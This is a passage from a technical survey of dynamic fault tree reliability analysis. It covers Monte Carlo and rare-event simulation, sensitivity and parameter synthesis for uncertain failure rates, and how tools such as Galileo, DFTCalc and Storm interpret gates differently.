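A program simulates the mission many times with random failures and counts how often the system fails. It only has to track the current state, so state-space explosion does not affect it. But the result is an estimate, and for a highly reliable system its margin of error can still be too wide after billions of runs. Researchers have therefore developed rare-event simulation, which makes simulated failures frequent and then corrects the estimate accordingly.

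### A single run

At the start of a run, the program draws a failure time for each basic event by picking a random number U between 0 and 1 and solving F(t) = U, which gives t = −ln(1 − U)/λ for an exponential distribution. It puts the failures in a queue. It then takes out the earliest failure, updates the gates, and changes the queue if a gate requires it, repeating these steps until the top event happens or the mission ends. The method is called discrete-event simulation because the clock jumps from one event to the next.

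The standby tree, OR(PAND(A, B), SPARE(B, C)), has the usual failure rates of 1 for the switch A, 2 for the primary B and 1 for the standby C while it waits. In one run, the program might draw failure times of 0.92 for A, 0.30 for B and 1.20 for C. B fails first, so the PAND gate can no longer fail, and the SPARE gate switches to C. This raises C's failure rate to 2, so the program discards C's old failure time and draws a new remaining life, say 0.69. A's failure at 0.92 has no effect. C fails at 0.30 + 0.69 = 0.99, so the system fails within a mission of length 1.

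To include repairs, the program adds a repair time to the queue whenever a part fails, and a new failure time whenever a repair ends. The work per run grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. However, each run can follow only one outcome, so the analyst must supply a rule for any race that the tree leaves undecided.

In *Dynamic fault tree analysis using Monte Carlo simulation in probabilistic safety assessment*, an early application to nuclear plants, Durga Rao, Gopika and colleagues (2009) used simulation partly because Markov models made it hard to represent the testing and maintenance of spares. Their results agreed well with published values for a system without repair, and with an analytical solution for a plant's electrical power supply, whose spares are tested and repaired. They then simulated a reactor regulation system as a large example. Since each run records when the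 system failed, they also obtained the distributions of failure and repair times from the same runs.

### How many runs are enough

If the system fails in k of N independent runs, the estimate of the unreliability p is k/N. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. Keeping the margin within a fraction r of p therefore takes

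N = 1.96² (1 − p) / (r² p)

runs. For a margin of 10% and a small p, this is about 384/p, the rule given by Budde, Biagi and colleagues (2019), in *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees*. In other words, the program has to run until it has seen about 384 system failures.

| System | Unreliability | Runs for a 10% margin | Runs for a 1% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby tree, mission of length 1 | 0.7476 | 130 | 13,000 |
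| Cascaded PAND, mission of length 1 | 0.00136 | 283,000 | 28 million |
| A highly reliable system | 10⁻⁹ | 3.8 × 10¹¹ | 3.8 × 10¹³ |

A computer that completes a million runs per second would need less than a second to reach a 10% margin for the cascaded PAND system. For the highly reliable system, it would need more than four days to reach the same margin and more than a year to reach a 1% margin.

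Stopping early gives little information about such a system. If a million runs produce no failure, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about three in a million.

### Importance sampling

A simulation can produce more failures by making them more likely and giving each one less weight. Budde, Biagi and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that comes up heads with probability 1/80. If the program raises the probability to 1/8, it has to count each head as 1/10. In 1,000 flips there are then about 125 heads instead of 12 or 13, and the estimate still averages 12.5/1,000, or 1/80. The variance is about one eleventh as large, so the program needs about one eleventh as many flips for the same precision.

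A run through a fault tree consists of many random steps. If a step has probability pᵢ in the real system and qᵢ in the simulation, the weight of the run is the product of the ratios,

L = (p₁/q₁)(p₂/q₂) … (pₙ/qₙ).

This is the likelihood ratio L. The estimate is the average of L over all runs, counting runs that do not end in system failure as zero. For continuous failure times, the program uses ratios of densities instead.

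In the cascaded PAND system, with a mission of length 0.1, each basic event occurs within the mission with probability 0.0952, and the unreliability is 0.0952¹²/3, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹³. Plain simulation would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ runs for a 10% margin. The program can instead draw each of the twelve failure times on the condition that it falls within the mission. Every run then has the weight 0.0952¹², the probability that all twelve events occur within the mission. The system fails if D is the last of the three groups to fail, which happens in one run out of three, so 768 runs are enough for the same margin, whatever the mission length.

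The same change would give a wrong answer for the standby tree. That system can fail even if its switch works throughout the mission, but a simulation that always breaks the switch within the mission never produces such a run. Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if every way the system can fail remains possible in the simulation.

Computing the weights also requires knowing the probabilities or densities, but the lifetimes do not have to be exponential. *Rare-Event Estimation for Dynamic Fault Trees* (2016) applies importance sampling to trees without repair whose parts may have Weibull, normal or log-normal lifetimes. With repairs, a run can have any number of steps, and good simulation probabilities are harder to choose. The best-developed methods therefore assume a Markov chain.

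### Path-ZVA

In a Markov chain, there is an ideal choice. Let π(x) be the probability that the system, starting from state x, fails before it returns to the state in which everything works. If the simulation moves from x to z with probability

q(x, z) = p(x, z) π(z)/π(x),

every run ends in failure. The factors π cancel along the run, so every run has the same weight, which is exactly the probability sought. The variance is zero and a single run is enough. The analyst cannot use this directly, because it requires knowing the answer for every state.

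Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2018), in *Path-ZVA*, replace π with an approximation based on the most likely routes to failure. ZVA stands for "zero variance approximation". The method first expresses each transition probability as roughly a power of a small number ε. Repairs usually have power 0 and failures power 1. The distance from a state to system failure is the smallest total power along any route, so in a simple model it is the number of further failures needed. The program then does the following:

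1. It searches outward from the starting state and stops once it has found every state that is no farther away than system failure itself.
2. It works backwards from system failure and adds up the probabilities of the shortest routes from each state it has found. These sums replace π.
3. It simulates with the resulting probabilities. If a run leaves the searched region, the program returns to the real probabilities for the rest of that run.

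A unit with two cold spares shows how well this can work. The unit in use fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour, one crew repairs failed units at a rate of 1 per hour, and the system fails when all three units are down. With one or two units down, the next event is a failure with probability 0.001/1.001, or about 0.001, and otherwise a repair. After the first failure, the shortest route to system failure is two more failures. The approximation is therefore about 0.001 with two units down and about 0.000001 with one down. It is zero with none down, since the simulation should not return to that state.

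With these values, the simulation always goes from one unit down to two units down, and from there to system failure in 999 cases out of 1,000. A run that goes straight to failure has a weight of 0.998999 × 10⁻⁶, and a run with one repair has a weight of 0.999996 × 10⁻⁶. The true probability is 0.999000 × 10⁻⁶, so a single run is almost certain to give an estimate within 0.1% of it. Plain simulation would need about 385 million runs for a 10% margin.

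This is the probability that the system fails during one cycle, between the first component failure and the moment everything works again. Engineers usually want the MTTF, which is the mean length of a cycle divided by this probability. Here a cycle takes about 1,001 hours, nearly all of it before the first component failure, so the MTTF is about a billion hours. Plain simulation can estimate the mean cycle length because doing so doesn't require observing a rare event.

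Reijsbergen and colleagues prove that the relative error stays bounded as failures become rarer. If the program uses the sums of route probabilities, as above, rather than the distances alone, the relative error shrinks towards zero. In one test, a system had four parts of each of two types and a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per cycle. With 10,000 runs, Path-ZVA estimated this probability with a margin of 0.01%. Balanced failure biasing, an older method that makes the next event a failure half the time, had a margin of 1.55%, and plain simulation produced no failures.

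They also tested a fault-tolerant database with 14.8 billion states, of which the search needed 1,147. They estimated its unavailability, the long-run fraction of time it is down, at 1.83 × 10⁻⁸. Two minutes of plain simulation gave a margin of 8.1%, and Path-ZVA reduced this to 0.19% in nearly the same time. Plain simulation would have taken about 1,800 times as long to match that. Balanced failure biasing did worse than plain simulation, with a margin of 14.9%, because its runs were much longer and it completed far fewer of them.

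An exact calculation is still better when the chain is small enough. For another database, with 421,875 states, the model checker PRISM typically found the answer within a second, while Path-ZVA took more than ten seconds. If a single crew repairs parts in the order they fail, each state has to include that order, which increases the number of states to 2.1 billion. Path-ZVA searched about 5,000 of them in 39 seconds and reached a margin of 2.5% after ten seconds of simulation.

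Redundancy is the method's weak point, as it was for the bounds computed from part of the state space. If twenty different parts must all fail, the search has to cover about a million combinations. The shortest routes to failure also may not account for most of the failure probability. Longer routes with an extra failure and repair are individually less likely, but there can be so many that they have a higher total probability.

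### Intervals that miss the true value

A poor choice of simulation probabilities can produce a narrow confidence interval that misses the true failure probability, because the program estimates the margin of error from the same runs as the probability itself. If most of the failure probability comes from a few kinds of run with very large weights, and none of these occurs in the simulation, both the estimate and its margin of error will be too small.

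Reijsbergen and colleagues produced this error deliberately. In their example, a crew starts repairing one type of part only after two have failed. Until then, a part of the other type can fail and return to service many times, each time taking the system around a loop. Balanced failure biasing gives each trip around the loop a probability of 1/4, although the real probability is close to 1, so runs with many trips are rare in the simulation and have very large weights. The true failure probability was 1.96 × 10⁻⁵, but 10,000 runs gave an estimate of 1.18 × 10⁻⁵ with a margin of 20%.

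A harder version, in which the system is even less likely to leave the loop, had a true value of 5.0 × 10⁻⁶.

| Method | Estimate | Stated margin |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced failure biasing | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 58% |
| A variant adapted to loops | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 80% |
| Path-ZVA | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02% or less |

The first estimate is too low by a factor of about 12,000, and an engineer could not tell this from its stated margin. Path-ZVA avoids the problem by finding such loops during its search and replacing each one with the probabilities of its exits.

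### DFTRES

*The Dynamic Fault Tree Rare Event Simulator*, by Budde, Ruijters and Stoelinga, describes DFTRES, a program that applies Path-ZVA to dynamic fault trees. DFTRES reduces the small automata that DFTCalc produces and joins pairs of them as long as the result stays small, by default at most 256 states. It then starts the search and the simulation. For a mission of limited length, it also uses forcing, which makes failures occur before the mission ends and corrects the weights accordingly. It can estimate the MTTF too, but only by plain simulation.

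DFTRES was tested on four trees with repair, including versions of the fault-tolerant parallel processor and the NASA handbook's example computer. For missions between 0.001 and 1 time units, it estimated unreliabilities down to about 10⁻³⁰ with a margin of error of 5%. Plain simulation would need more than 10³³ runs to estimate a probability that small with the same precision. DFTRES took seconds, and its running time depended mostly on the tree, especially the length of the shortest route to failure, and hardly on how small the probability was.

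Budde, Ruijters and Stoelinga warn in a footnote that the program's 95% confidence intervals can contain the true value far less than 95% of the time, because the weights have extreme distributions. An analyst can check for this on a smaller version of the tree, for which an exact method still works. Agreement between repeated simulations is weaker evidence, because all of them can miss the same rare runs.

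### Importance splitting

Importance splitting copies a run when it gets closer to system failure and lets the copies continue independently, without changing the probabilities. It does not require knowing any rates or densities, but the program must be able to save the complete state of a run and restart from it.

The coin that lands heads with probability 1/80 also illustrates this method. Budde, Biagi and colleagues look for at least three heads in eight flips, which has a probability of about 0.000104. If the first flip is a head, the program makes seven copies of the run, and each success among them counts as 1/7. If one of these copies gets a second head, the program makes five copies of it, and each success among those counts as 1/7 · 1/5 = 1/35. The program doesn't copy runs without heads.

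The method works because it divides one rare event into several less rare ones:

- The probability of at least one head is 0.0957.
- Given one head, the probability of at least two is 0.0435.
- Given two heads, the probability of at least three is 0.0251.

The product is again 0.000104. If the program could estimate the three stages independently, about 27,000 partial runs for each would give a 10% margin, compared with 3.7 million complete runs for plain simulation.

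The two common versions are Fixed Effort and RESTART. Fixed Effort starts a fixed number of runs in each stage. If two of five runs reach the first threshold, three of five reach the second and two of five reach the rare event, the estimate is 2/5 · 3/5 · 2/5 = 0.096. RESTART follows one run and copies it whenever it crosses a threshold upwards. It stops a copy that falls back below the threshold where it was created, but lets the original run continue. This makes RESTART suitable for estimating unavailability, where the simulated system keeps failing and recovering indefinitely.

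Copying a run in a fault tree also copies the failure times already in the queue. All the copies would then have the same next failure, which reduces the benefit of having several. Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of non-Markovian repairable fault trees through rare event simulation*, changed their simulator, FIG, to draw these times again for each copy. If a part has already run for a time s, its new remaining life is

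F⁻¹(U + (1 − U)F(s)) − s,

which takes its age into account. For distributions without a simple inverse, such as the log-normal, FIG draws complete lifetimes until one is longer than s. If the part has already outlived 75% of its kind, this could take too many attempts, so FIG keeps the old value.

### Measuring how close a run is to failure

The program needs an importance function, which gives each state a number that rises as the system gets closer to failure. Experts used to write this function by hand for each system, but a fault tree already describes how failures combine, so Budde and colleagues calculate the importance from the tree, starting at the leaves. A basic event has importance 1 if it has failed and 0 if it is working. For each gate, the program first divides each input's importance by the largest value that input can have, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

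| Gate | Importance, before scaling to a whole number |
|---|---|
| AND | sum of the inputs' shares |
| OR | largest share |
| k-out-of-n | sum of the k largest shares |
| SPARE | sum of the shares, or the maximum once the gate has failed |
| PAND | first input's share, plus the second's if the first failed first, otherwise minus the second's |

The minus sign in the last row is reasonable for PAND(A, B), where an early failure of B makes the gate fail-safe. It can be misleading in the cascaded PAND system, PAND(A, PAND(C, D)). Suppose three of the four events under A have happened. If no other part has failed, the top gate's importance is 0.75. If all four events under C have happened as well, the system is closer to failure, but the importance falls to 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 because the inner gate has made progress before A has failed. The program would therefore drop copies as the system gets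 closer to failure. The equivalent tree PAND(AND(A, C), D) avoids this problem, because the first input's share rises from 0.375 to 0.875 between the two cases. A bad importance function wastes computing time but does not bias the estimate.

Budde and Stoelinga (2020) derive the importance function from minimal cut sets instead. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together bring the system down, none of which can be left out. The importance of a state is the largest number of failed events in any one of these sets. This ignores the order in which events fail, so Budde and colleagues use it only for trees without PAND gates. The number of cut sets can also grow exponentially with the size of the tree, while the work for the gate-by-gate function grows only linearly.

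Neither function uses the failure and repair rates, so FIG also uses trial runs to choose the thresholds. One procedure places a threshold at the next level of importance if fewer than half of the trial runs reach that level. If one trial run in ten gets from one threshold to the next, the program makes ten copies of each run that reaches the first, so that on average one copy reaches the second.

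### Trees with non-exponential repairs

Budde and colleagues compared FIG's methods with plain simulation on 27 trees with repair, which were versions of seven systems. The failure and repair times followed seven kinds of distribution, including uniform, Weibull and log-normal. They gave each method the same computing time on a given tree and repeated every experiment ten times to compare the widths of the confidence intervals.

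For unavailability, RESTART with the gate-by-gate function generally did at least as well as plain simulation, and its advantage grew as failures became rarer. For unreliability over 1,000 time units, it was no better than plain simulation. Fixed Effort did much better on some of these trees. For the most redundant version of the example computer, its intervals were about 100 times narrower than those of plain simulation, which would have to run about 10,000 times as long to match them. In a series of trees with shared spares, only Fixed Effort consistently gave intervals that excluded zero. The gate-by-gate function was usually the best of the three importance functions, though its advantage was less clear for unreliability.

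Fixed Effort often failed completely on a model of high-voltage railway cabinets. Even in the smallest version, at least six basic events have to fail before the system does. The parts last between about 2.5 and 12 time units on average, while a repair takes at most 0.45, so nearly every partial failure is repaired before the next one occurs. If no run in some stage reaches the next threshold, Fixed Effort returns an estimate of zero and has to start again. This happened more often in the smaller versions, because Budde and colleagues gave them less computing time. RESTART and plain simulation, which continue with the next event, performed better.

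RESTART can also fail by making too many copies. For one tree, the trial runs led FIG to make 2,234 copies at a single threshold, although it seldom made more than 200 elsewhere. The program spent its 30 minutes simulating these copies and produced no interval.

Splitting also depends on the system approaching failure gradually. If one component can bring the system down by itself and fails during the mission with probability 10⁻⁹, there is no intermediate state to copy, and splitting is no better than plain simulation. Importance sampling handles this case easily by raising that component's failure rate. Splitting is often better for systems with many layers of redundancy, because each failed layer adds a stage at which runs can be copied, while Path-ZVA has to search more states and consider longer routes. But redundancy does not help splitting if repairs undo each stage almost as soon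 as a run reaches it, as in the railway cabinets.

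## Unknown failure rates and sensitivity

Every calculation so far has required a number for each failure rate. Engineers often have only a rough estimate, because a part is new or has rarely failed. They can leave such a rate as a symbol and work out how strongly the result depends on it, or which values would be acceptable. They can also describe their uncertainty about the rate with a probability distribution and calculate how uncertain the result is for the whole system.

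A Markov chain with symbols among its rates is called a parametric Markov chain. Codetta Raiteri (2003), in *Development of a Dynamic Fault Tree Solver based on Coloured Petri Nets*, uses the similar term "parametric fault tree" differently, for a tree in which replicated subtrees are drawn only once.

### The MTTF as a formula

When unknown failure rates are left as symbols, a program builds the Markov chain as usual, because the gates determine which states exist as long as every rate is positive. Analysts normally assume this, since a rate of zero would remove transitions. Ghadhab and colleagues keep the hardware rates of their vehicle designs symbolic, so they can try a new rate without rebuilding the chain. However, the chain may be larger than usual, because two parts count as identical only if they share a symbol. Giving every part its own unknown rate therefore rules out most symmetry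 reduction.

Take a primary unit with failure rate λ and one warm spare of the same type with dormancy factor d. The first failure occurs at rate λ + dλ and the second at rate λ, so

MTTF = 1/((1 + d)λ) + 1/λ = (2 + d)/((1 + d)λ).

The equations for the MTTF involve only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Their solution is therefore always a rational function of the rates, which means one polynomial divided by another. The probability that the system ever fails is also a rational function. The unreliability is not, because it contains exponentials. For the same two units it is

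1 − ((1 + d)e^(−λt) − e^(−(1+d)λt))/d.

Differentiating the MTTF shows how sensitive it is to each symbol:

∂MTTF/∂λ = −(2 + d)/((1 + d)λ²) and ∂MTTF/∂d = −1/((1 + d)²λ).

At a failure rate of λ = 1 and a dormancy factor of d = 0.5, the partial derivatives of the MTTF with respect to λ and d are −1.67 and −0.44. A small increase in λ lowers the MTTF by about the same percentage, while a 10% increase in d lowers it by only about 1.3%. An engineer who can measure only one of the two should therefore choose λ.

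If the units have different rates, λ for the primary and μ for the spare, the formula becomes

MTTF = (λ² + λμ + dμ²)/(λμ(λ + dμ)).

With both rates at 1 and d = 0.5, the derivative is −0.78 for the primary's rate and −0.89 for the spare's, so improving the spare helps slightly more. With a hot or a cold spare, the two derivatives are equal.

### Sensitivity module by module

An analyst who only needs derivatives can avoid symbols altogether. For trees with modules, Volk and colleagues point to a method that Ou and Dugan published in 2000. The underlying calculus is the chain rule. If a component with rate λ belongs to a module with failure probability p, the unreliability U changes by

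dU/dλ = (∂U/∂p) · (dp/dλ).

The second factor requires only the module's own Markov chain. The first is Birnbaum's measure of importance, which Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, derive as the probability of the top event if the module has failed, minus that probability if the module works. Basgöze and colleagues calculate it on the BDD that remains after they replace the dynamic modules with basic events.

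For the cardiac assist system, with a mission of length 1 and an unreliability of 0.6579, the chain rule gives the following values.

| Rate | Present value | Derivative of the unreliability | Effect of a 10% increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbar switch | 0.2 | 0.342 | 0.0068 |
| Both processors | 0.5 | 0.157 | 0.0079 |
| Both motors | 1 | 0.171 | 0.0171 |
| All three pumps | 1 | 0.167 | 0.0167 |
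| Motor switch | 0.01 | 0.085 | 0.0001 |

The crossbar switch has the largest derivative, but the motors and pumps have the largest effect for the same percentage change, because their rates are higher. A derivative also describes only the effect of small changes. Solving the motor unit again shows that if the motor switch's true rate were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the system's unreliability would rise by 0.0074, more than a 10% error in the crossbar switch's rate would cause.

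In *Modular Criticality Analysis for Dynamic Fault Trees*, Sher, Stoelinga and Volk (2024) also work module by module to find how critical each component is, and their experiments show that this mitigates state-space explosion. In *Calculation of the System Unavailability Measures of Component Importance Using the D2T2*, Andrews and Lunt extend Birnbaum's and several other importance measures to trees whose modules need a mixture of BDDs, Petri nets and Markov chains.

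A tree without useful modules needs derivatives of the whole chain. In matrix form, the usual equations for the MTTF are m = Am + b, where A contains the jump probabilities and b the mean waiting times. Differentiating with respect to one rate gives

(I − A)m′ = A′m + b′,

where I is the identity matrix and a prime marks a derivative. Each rate therefore takes one more set of linear equations, with the same matrix on the left. Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, compute derivatives for models with more than a million states and thousands of parameters. They can also pick out the parameters with the largest derivatives without computing all of them.

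Simulation can also estimate derivatives without storing the chain. Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026), in *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, add up the derivative of the logarithm of each step's probability along a run and multiply the sum by the run's result. In a fault tree, a part with rate λ that fails at age x would contribute 1/λ − x to the sum, and a part still working at the end of a mission of length t would contribute −t. The average of these products over all runs, counting runs without a system failure as zero, estimates the derivative of the unreliability. For a single component with λ = t = 1, the expected value is e^(−1), or about 0.368, which equals the derivative of 1 − e^(−λ) at λ = 1.

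Gall and his co-authors tested the method on artificial chains with 100 parameters. On the largest, with about 260,000 states, an exact solver took more than 200 seconds. With a million runs, the sampled derivatives differed from the exact ones by about 1%. The tests included no fault trees. A highly reliable system would be hard for this method because almost every run would count as zero.

### Which rates are acceptable

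Derivatives show how small changes to one set of rates affect the result. Parameter synthesis covers a whole range of rates and divides it into regions that certainly meet a requirement, regions that certainly violate it, and regions that remain undecided.

Suppose the primary and its warm spare must have an MTTF of at least 1.5. The MTTF falls as λ or d rises, so in any rectangle of rates it is lowest at the corner where both are largest and highest at the corner where both are smallest.

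| λ | d | Lowest MTTF | Highest MTTF | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0 to 1 | 1.50 | 2.50 | surely met |
| 1.0 to 1.4 | 0 to 1 | 1.07 | 2.00 | undecided |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | 0 to 1 | 0.94 | 1.43 | surely missed |

A program splits the undecided rectangle and checks the pieces. After a split into quarters, only the quarter with λ above 1.2 and d above 0.5 is decided, because its highest MTTF is 1.39. The exact boundary is the curve λ = (2 + d)/(1.5(1 + d)), so rectangles can never completely fill the space on either side. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2019) therefore also treats an approximate version of the problem, in which the program has to decide only a large fraction of the space.

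Volk and colleagues introduced rate synthesis for dynamic fault trees in 2016, using the program PROPhESY. It computes the rational function and its derivatives, then uses an SMT solver to prove that a whole region lies on one side of the threshold. One of their examples is a motorbike whose two wheels share a spare. The back wheel has a failure rate of 1, and the rates of the front wheel and the spare are unknown. PROPhESY maps the combinations of these two rates that keep the MTTF above 1.5.

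The solver is needed because the corners of a region may not reveal its extremes. Volk and colleagues show a small tree whose MTTF is not monotonic in its one unknown rate. The same happens if a system fails when C fails or when PAND(B, D) fails, with rate 1 for C, 100 for B and x for D. Its MTTF is

(1 + x + 100/(1 + x))/(101 + x).

If D hardly ever fails, the system lasts until C fails, which takes 1 time unit on average. If x is about 10, B usually fails first and D soon after, and the MTTF drops to 0.18. If x is very large, D nearly always fails before B, the PAND gate becomes fail-safe, and the MTTF rises back towards 1. Both x = 1 and x = 100 meet a required MTTF of 0.5, but almost no value between them does.

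PROPhESY handled trees from the literature with up to 20 basic events and three unknown rates. For the standard version of the NASA handbook's example computer, it computed the rational function in five seconds, with more than 400 terms in the numerator. Deciding 90% of the parameter space took up to four minutes. Volk and colleagues considered larger trees an open problem because the symbols appear throughout the state space.

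The number of terms alone can become too large to handle. A polynomial of degree 20 has at most 21 terms with one symbol, 1,771 with three and about 30 million with ten. Volk and colleagues also left out trees with undecided races and, more importantly for fault tree analysis, the unreliability for a given mission time.

### Larger chains and fixed missions

Parameter lifting, from *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016), avoids computing the rational function. It gives each state its own copy of every parameter and lets the copies take different values. The best and worst values for each state are then at the ends of the permitted range, so the program only has to solve models with known numbers.

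In the tree with the unknown rate x, suppose x is between 5 and 20. This rate matters in the starting state and in the state where only B has failed. If x can take a different value in each state, the MTTF is lowest when x is 5 in the first and 20 in the second, and highest when these values are swapped. This gives an interval from 0.10 to 0.31, whereas the true MTTF only ranges from 0.18 to 0.21. The wider interval still proves that no x in the range achieves a required MTTF of 0.5. If it didn't, the program would split the range of x, which brings the values in the two states closer together.

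The 2016 paper reports that lifting handles millions of states and thousands of transitions that contain symbols. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) refines the approximation step by step. Models with many symbols remain difficult because each split multiplies the number of regions. According to Gall and colleagues, even the best synthesis tools can rarely handle more than dozens of parameters.

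Ten years after Volk and colleagues set aside fixed mission times, van de Glind, Volk and Willemse (2026), in *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability*, dealt with both missions and undecided choices. They divide the mission into short steps, assume at most one transition per step, and apply parameter lifting to the resulting model. If E is the highest exit rate of any state, keeping the error from the steps below ε takes about

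(Et)²/(2ε)

steps. For the standby tree, with E = 4 and a mission of length 1, an error of 0.001 takes 8,000 steps. For a ten-hour mission of the fault-tolerant parallel processor, whose parts rarely fail, about 160 steps keep the error to one in a million. An error of 10⁻¹⁰, which a highly reliable system might require, would take 1.6 million.

The measured times follow this formula. For one small model, checking took 12.5 seconds with a permitted error of 0.001 and 124 seconds with 0.0001. For ordinary Markov chains, an older program, PRISM-PSY, is much faster because it doesn't need the steps. It decided 99.9% of the parameter space of two models in 67 and 20 seconds, while the new method had decided 73% and 89% after 15 minutes. But PRISM-PSY accepts only rates that are a constant times one symbol, and it cannot handle undecided choices. Van de Glind and colleagues mention dynamic fault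 trees as an application but did not test any. Their benchmarks had at most 6,912 states, and most had two unknown parameters.

### Intervals instead of symbols

When an engineer knows only the lowest and highest value of each failure rate, two ordinary calculations are often enough to bound the system's unreliability. In a static tree without repair, a higher failure rate never makes the system more reliable, so setting all the rates to their lowest values and then to their highest gives the exact limits.

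This rule can fail for a PAND gate, as it did for PAND(A, B) earlier. If A has rate 1 and B's rate ranges from 0.5 to 10, the gate's unreliability at time 1 is 0.135 at the lower end of the range and 0.091 at the upper end. It is highest, at 0.231, when B's rate is close to 2.

In an interval Markov chain, every transition has a range, and the analysis computes the extremes over all of them. The resulting bounds are safe, but the same unknown rate can have different values in different states, as in parameter lifting before any splitting. Such a chain would give the interval from 0.10 to 0.31 in the example above. Intervals also don't distinguish likely values from unlikely ones, so the limits may come from a combination of extreme rates that no engineer would expect.

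### Drawing the rates from a distribution

If engineers can give a probability distribution for the unknown rates, a program can draw a set of rates, solve the tree with them, and repeat. In *Sampling-Based Verification of CTMCs with Uncertain Rates* (2022), Badings, Jansen and colleagues suggest that the distribution could come from several experts' estimates or from Bayesian statistics.

Using the average of an unknown failure rate can give too low a failure probability, especially when redundant parts share that rate. Suppose two hot units of one type both have rate 1 or both have rate 3, with equal probability. For a mission of length 0.01, the probability that both fail is 0.00049 on average, but using the mean rate of 2 gives 0.00039. Drawing the two rates independently would also give 0.00039, because it ignores that a bad batch affects both units.

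About 100 draws can be enough for a useful range. For a single quantity, the next draw falls between the lowest and highest of 100 earlier results with probability 99/101, or about 98%. Badings and colleagues extend this to the unreliability at many time points at once, with a guarantee for the resulting band. The table shows a small version of the railway crossing. The band contains all the sampled curves, and the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

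| Draws | Guaranteed share of new curves inside the band | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.5% | 95.4% |
| 200 | 91.2% | 98.0% |
| 400 | 95.8% | 99.0% |
| 800 | 97.7% | 99.5% |

The number of unknown rates hardly matters, because each draw produces an ordinary tree with known rates. Badings and colleagues analysed railway crossings with up to 29 unknown rates and a version of the NASA example computer with 24, compared with three for PROPhESY.

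For the largest trees, the program built only part of each chain and computed bounds. One exact calculation for the example computer took 15 minutes, while 100 approximate calculations, each with upper and lower bounds within 1% of each other, took a little over three minutes in total. Loose bounds weaken the guarantee. For one railway crossing, the guarantee at first covered only 2.1% of new curves, but it covered 74.7% after the program tightened the bounds for 31 of the 100 draws.

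Sampling does not show which rates are acceptable, and it can miss a small region of unacceptable ones. Its guarantee applies only to rates drawn from the chosen distribution. If the experts' estimates are all too low, the true curve may lie outside the band no matter how many samples the program draws.

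## Why tools give different answers for the same tree

Two programs can compute different unreliabilities for the same tree even when every failure rate is known. They may define a gate's behavior differently, or their numerical methods may have different errors. One program may lack a feature, so the engineer must redraw the tree for it. Differences in gate definitions are the hardest to notice, because each program can solve its own version of the tree exactly, and more computing time will not reduce the gap between the answers.

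### Two inputs that fail at once

One way tools differ is in how they treat parts that an FDEP gate makes fail at the same instant. Suppose the top event is PAND(A, B) and an FDEP gate makes A and B fail when T occurs. A, B and T each have rate 1, and the mission has length 1.

If A fails before B and T, either of the other two then completes the sequence. This happens within the mission with probability

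(1 − 3e^(−2) + 2e^(−3))/3 = 0.2312,

and every reading counts it. If T occurs first, which has probability (1 − e^(−3))/3 = 0.3167, A and B fail together and the answer depends on the reading.

| When T takes out A and B together | Unreliability |
|---|---|
| The gate fails | 0.548 |
| The gate does not fail | 0.231 |
| A fair coin decides which input failed first | 0.390 |
| The order stays open | 0.231 to 0.548 |

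The correct reading depends on the system. For example, A could be the switch of a standby system, B the primary, and T a power cut that disables both. Nothing can then bring in the standby, so the gate should fail. In this case, a tool that ignores simultaneous failures would give less than half the true value.

### How Galileo, DFTCalc and Storm read the gates

*One Net Fits All* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2018) compares the rules behind the main tools. It builds on an earlier catalogue of such differences, *Uncovering Dynamic Fault Trees* (2016).

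| Rule | Galileo | DFTCalc | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs of a PAND gate fail at once | gate fails | gate does not fail | gate fails |
| Order in which gates react to a failure | from the leaves up | any | from the leaves up |
| When FDEP gates act | before other gates | in any order with them | after other gates |
| Undecided choices | equal probabilities | open | open only for FDEP gates |
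| Idle spare that needs a spare of its own | not supported | waits until it is in use | claims one at once |

For the triggered PAND gate, Galileo's rules give 0.548 because Galileo marks A and B as failed before it evaluates any gate. DFTCalc and Storm propagate the two failures one at a time, in either order, so both give the whole interval. Storm counts simultaneous failures, but none occur here because it evaluates the PAND gate after each triggered failure.

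Replacing the FDEP gate with OR gates changes Storm's answer, although it should make no difference without repair. In PAND(OR(A, T), OR(B, T)), Storm evaluates both OR gates before the PAND gate, so the PAND gate's two inputs fail together when T fails, and the unreliability is 0.548.

The next table applies the rules to this tree and two others. In one, B itself triggers A. In the other, T causes both primaries to fail, and two SPARE gates then compete for a cold spare C. All rates are again 1, and the mission length is 1.

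| Tree | Galileo | DFTCalc | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAND(A, B), T triggers A and B | 0.548 | 0.231 to 0.548 | 0.231 to 0.548 |
| PAND(OR(A, T), OR(B, T)) | 0.548 | 0.231 to 0.548 | 0.548 |
| PAND(A, B), B triggers A | 0.632 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| PAND(SPARE(A, C), SPARE(B, C)), T triggers A and B | 0.201 | 0.122 to 0.280 | 0.122 to 0.280 |

In the third row, the gate fails under Galileo's rules whenever B fails, because A has already failed or fails together with B. In the other two tools, the gate becomes fail-safe before B's failure can propagate to A.

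In the last row, when T causes both primaries to fail, the top event can still occur only if the second SPARE gate claims the spare first. Galileo gives each gate an equal chance of claiming it and returns a single number, without indicating that the tree doesn't specify which gate gets the spare.

Tools also differ on whether an idle spare can claim a spare of its own. Junges and colleagues describe a main radio and a reserve radio, each with an antenna and a power adapter, and one battery that can replace either adapter. Suppose the reserve radio's adapter fails, then its antenna, and then the main radio's adapter. In Storm, the reserve radio claims the battery as soon as its own adapter fails, even though the radio is idle. The main radio is then left without power when its adapter fails, and the system is down. In DFTCalc, the battery is still free at that point, so the main radio keeps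 running.

### Simulators

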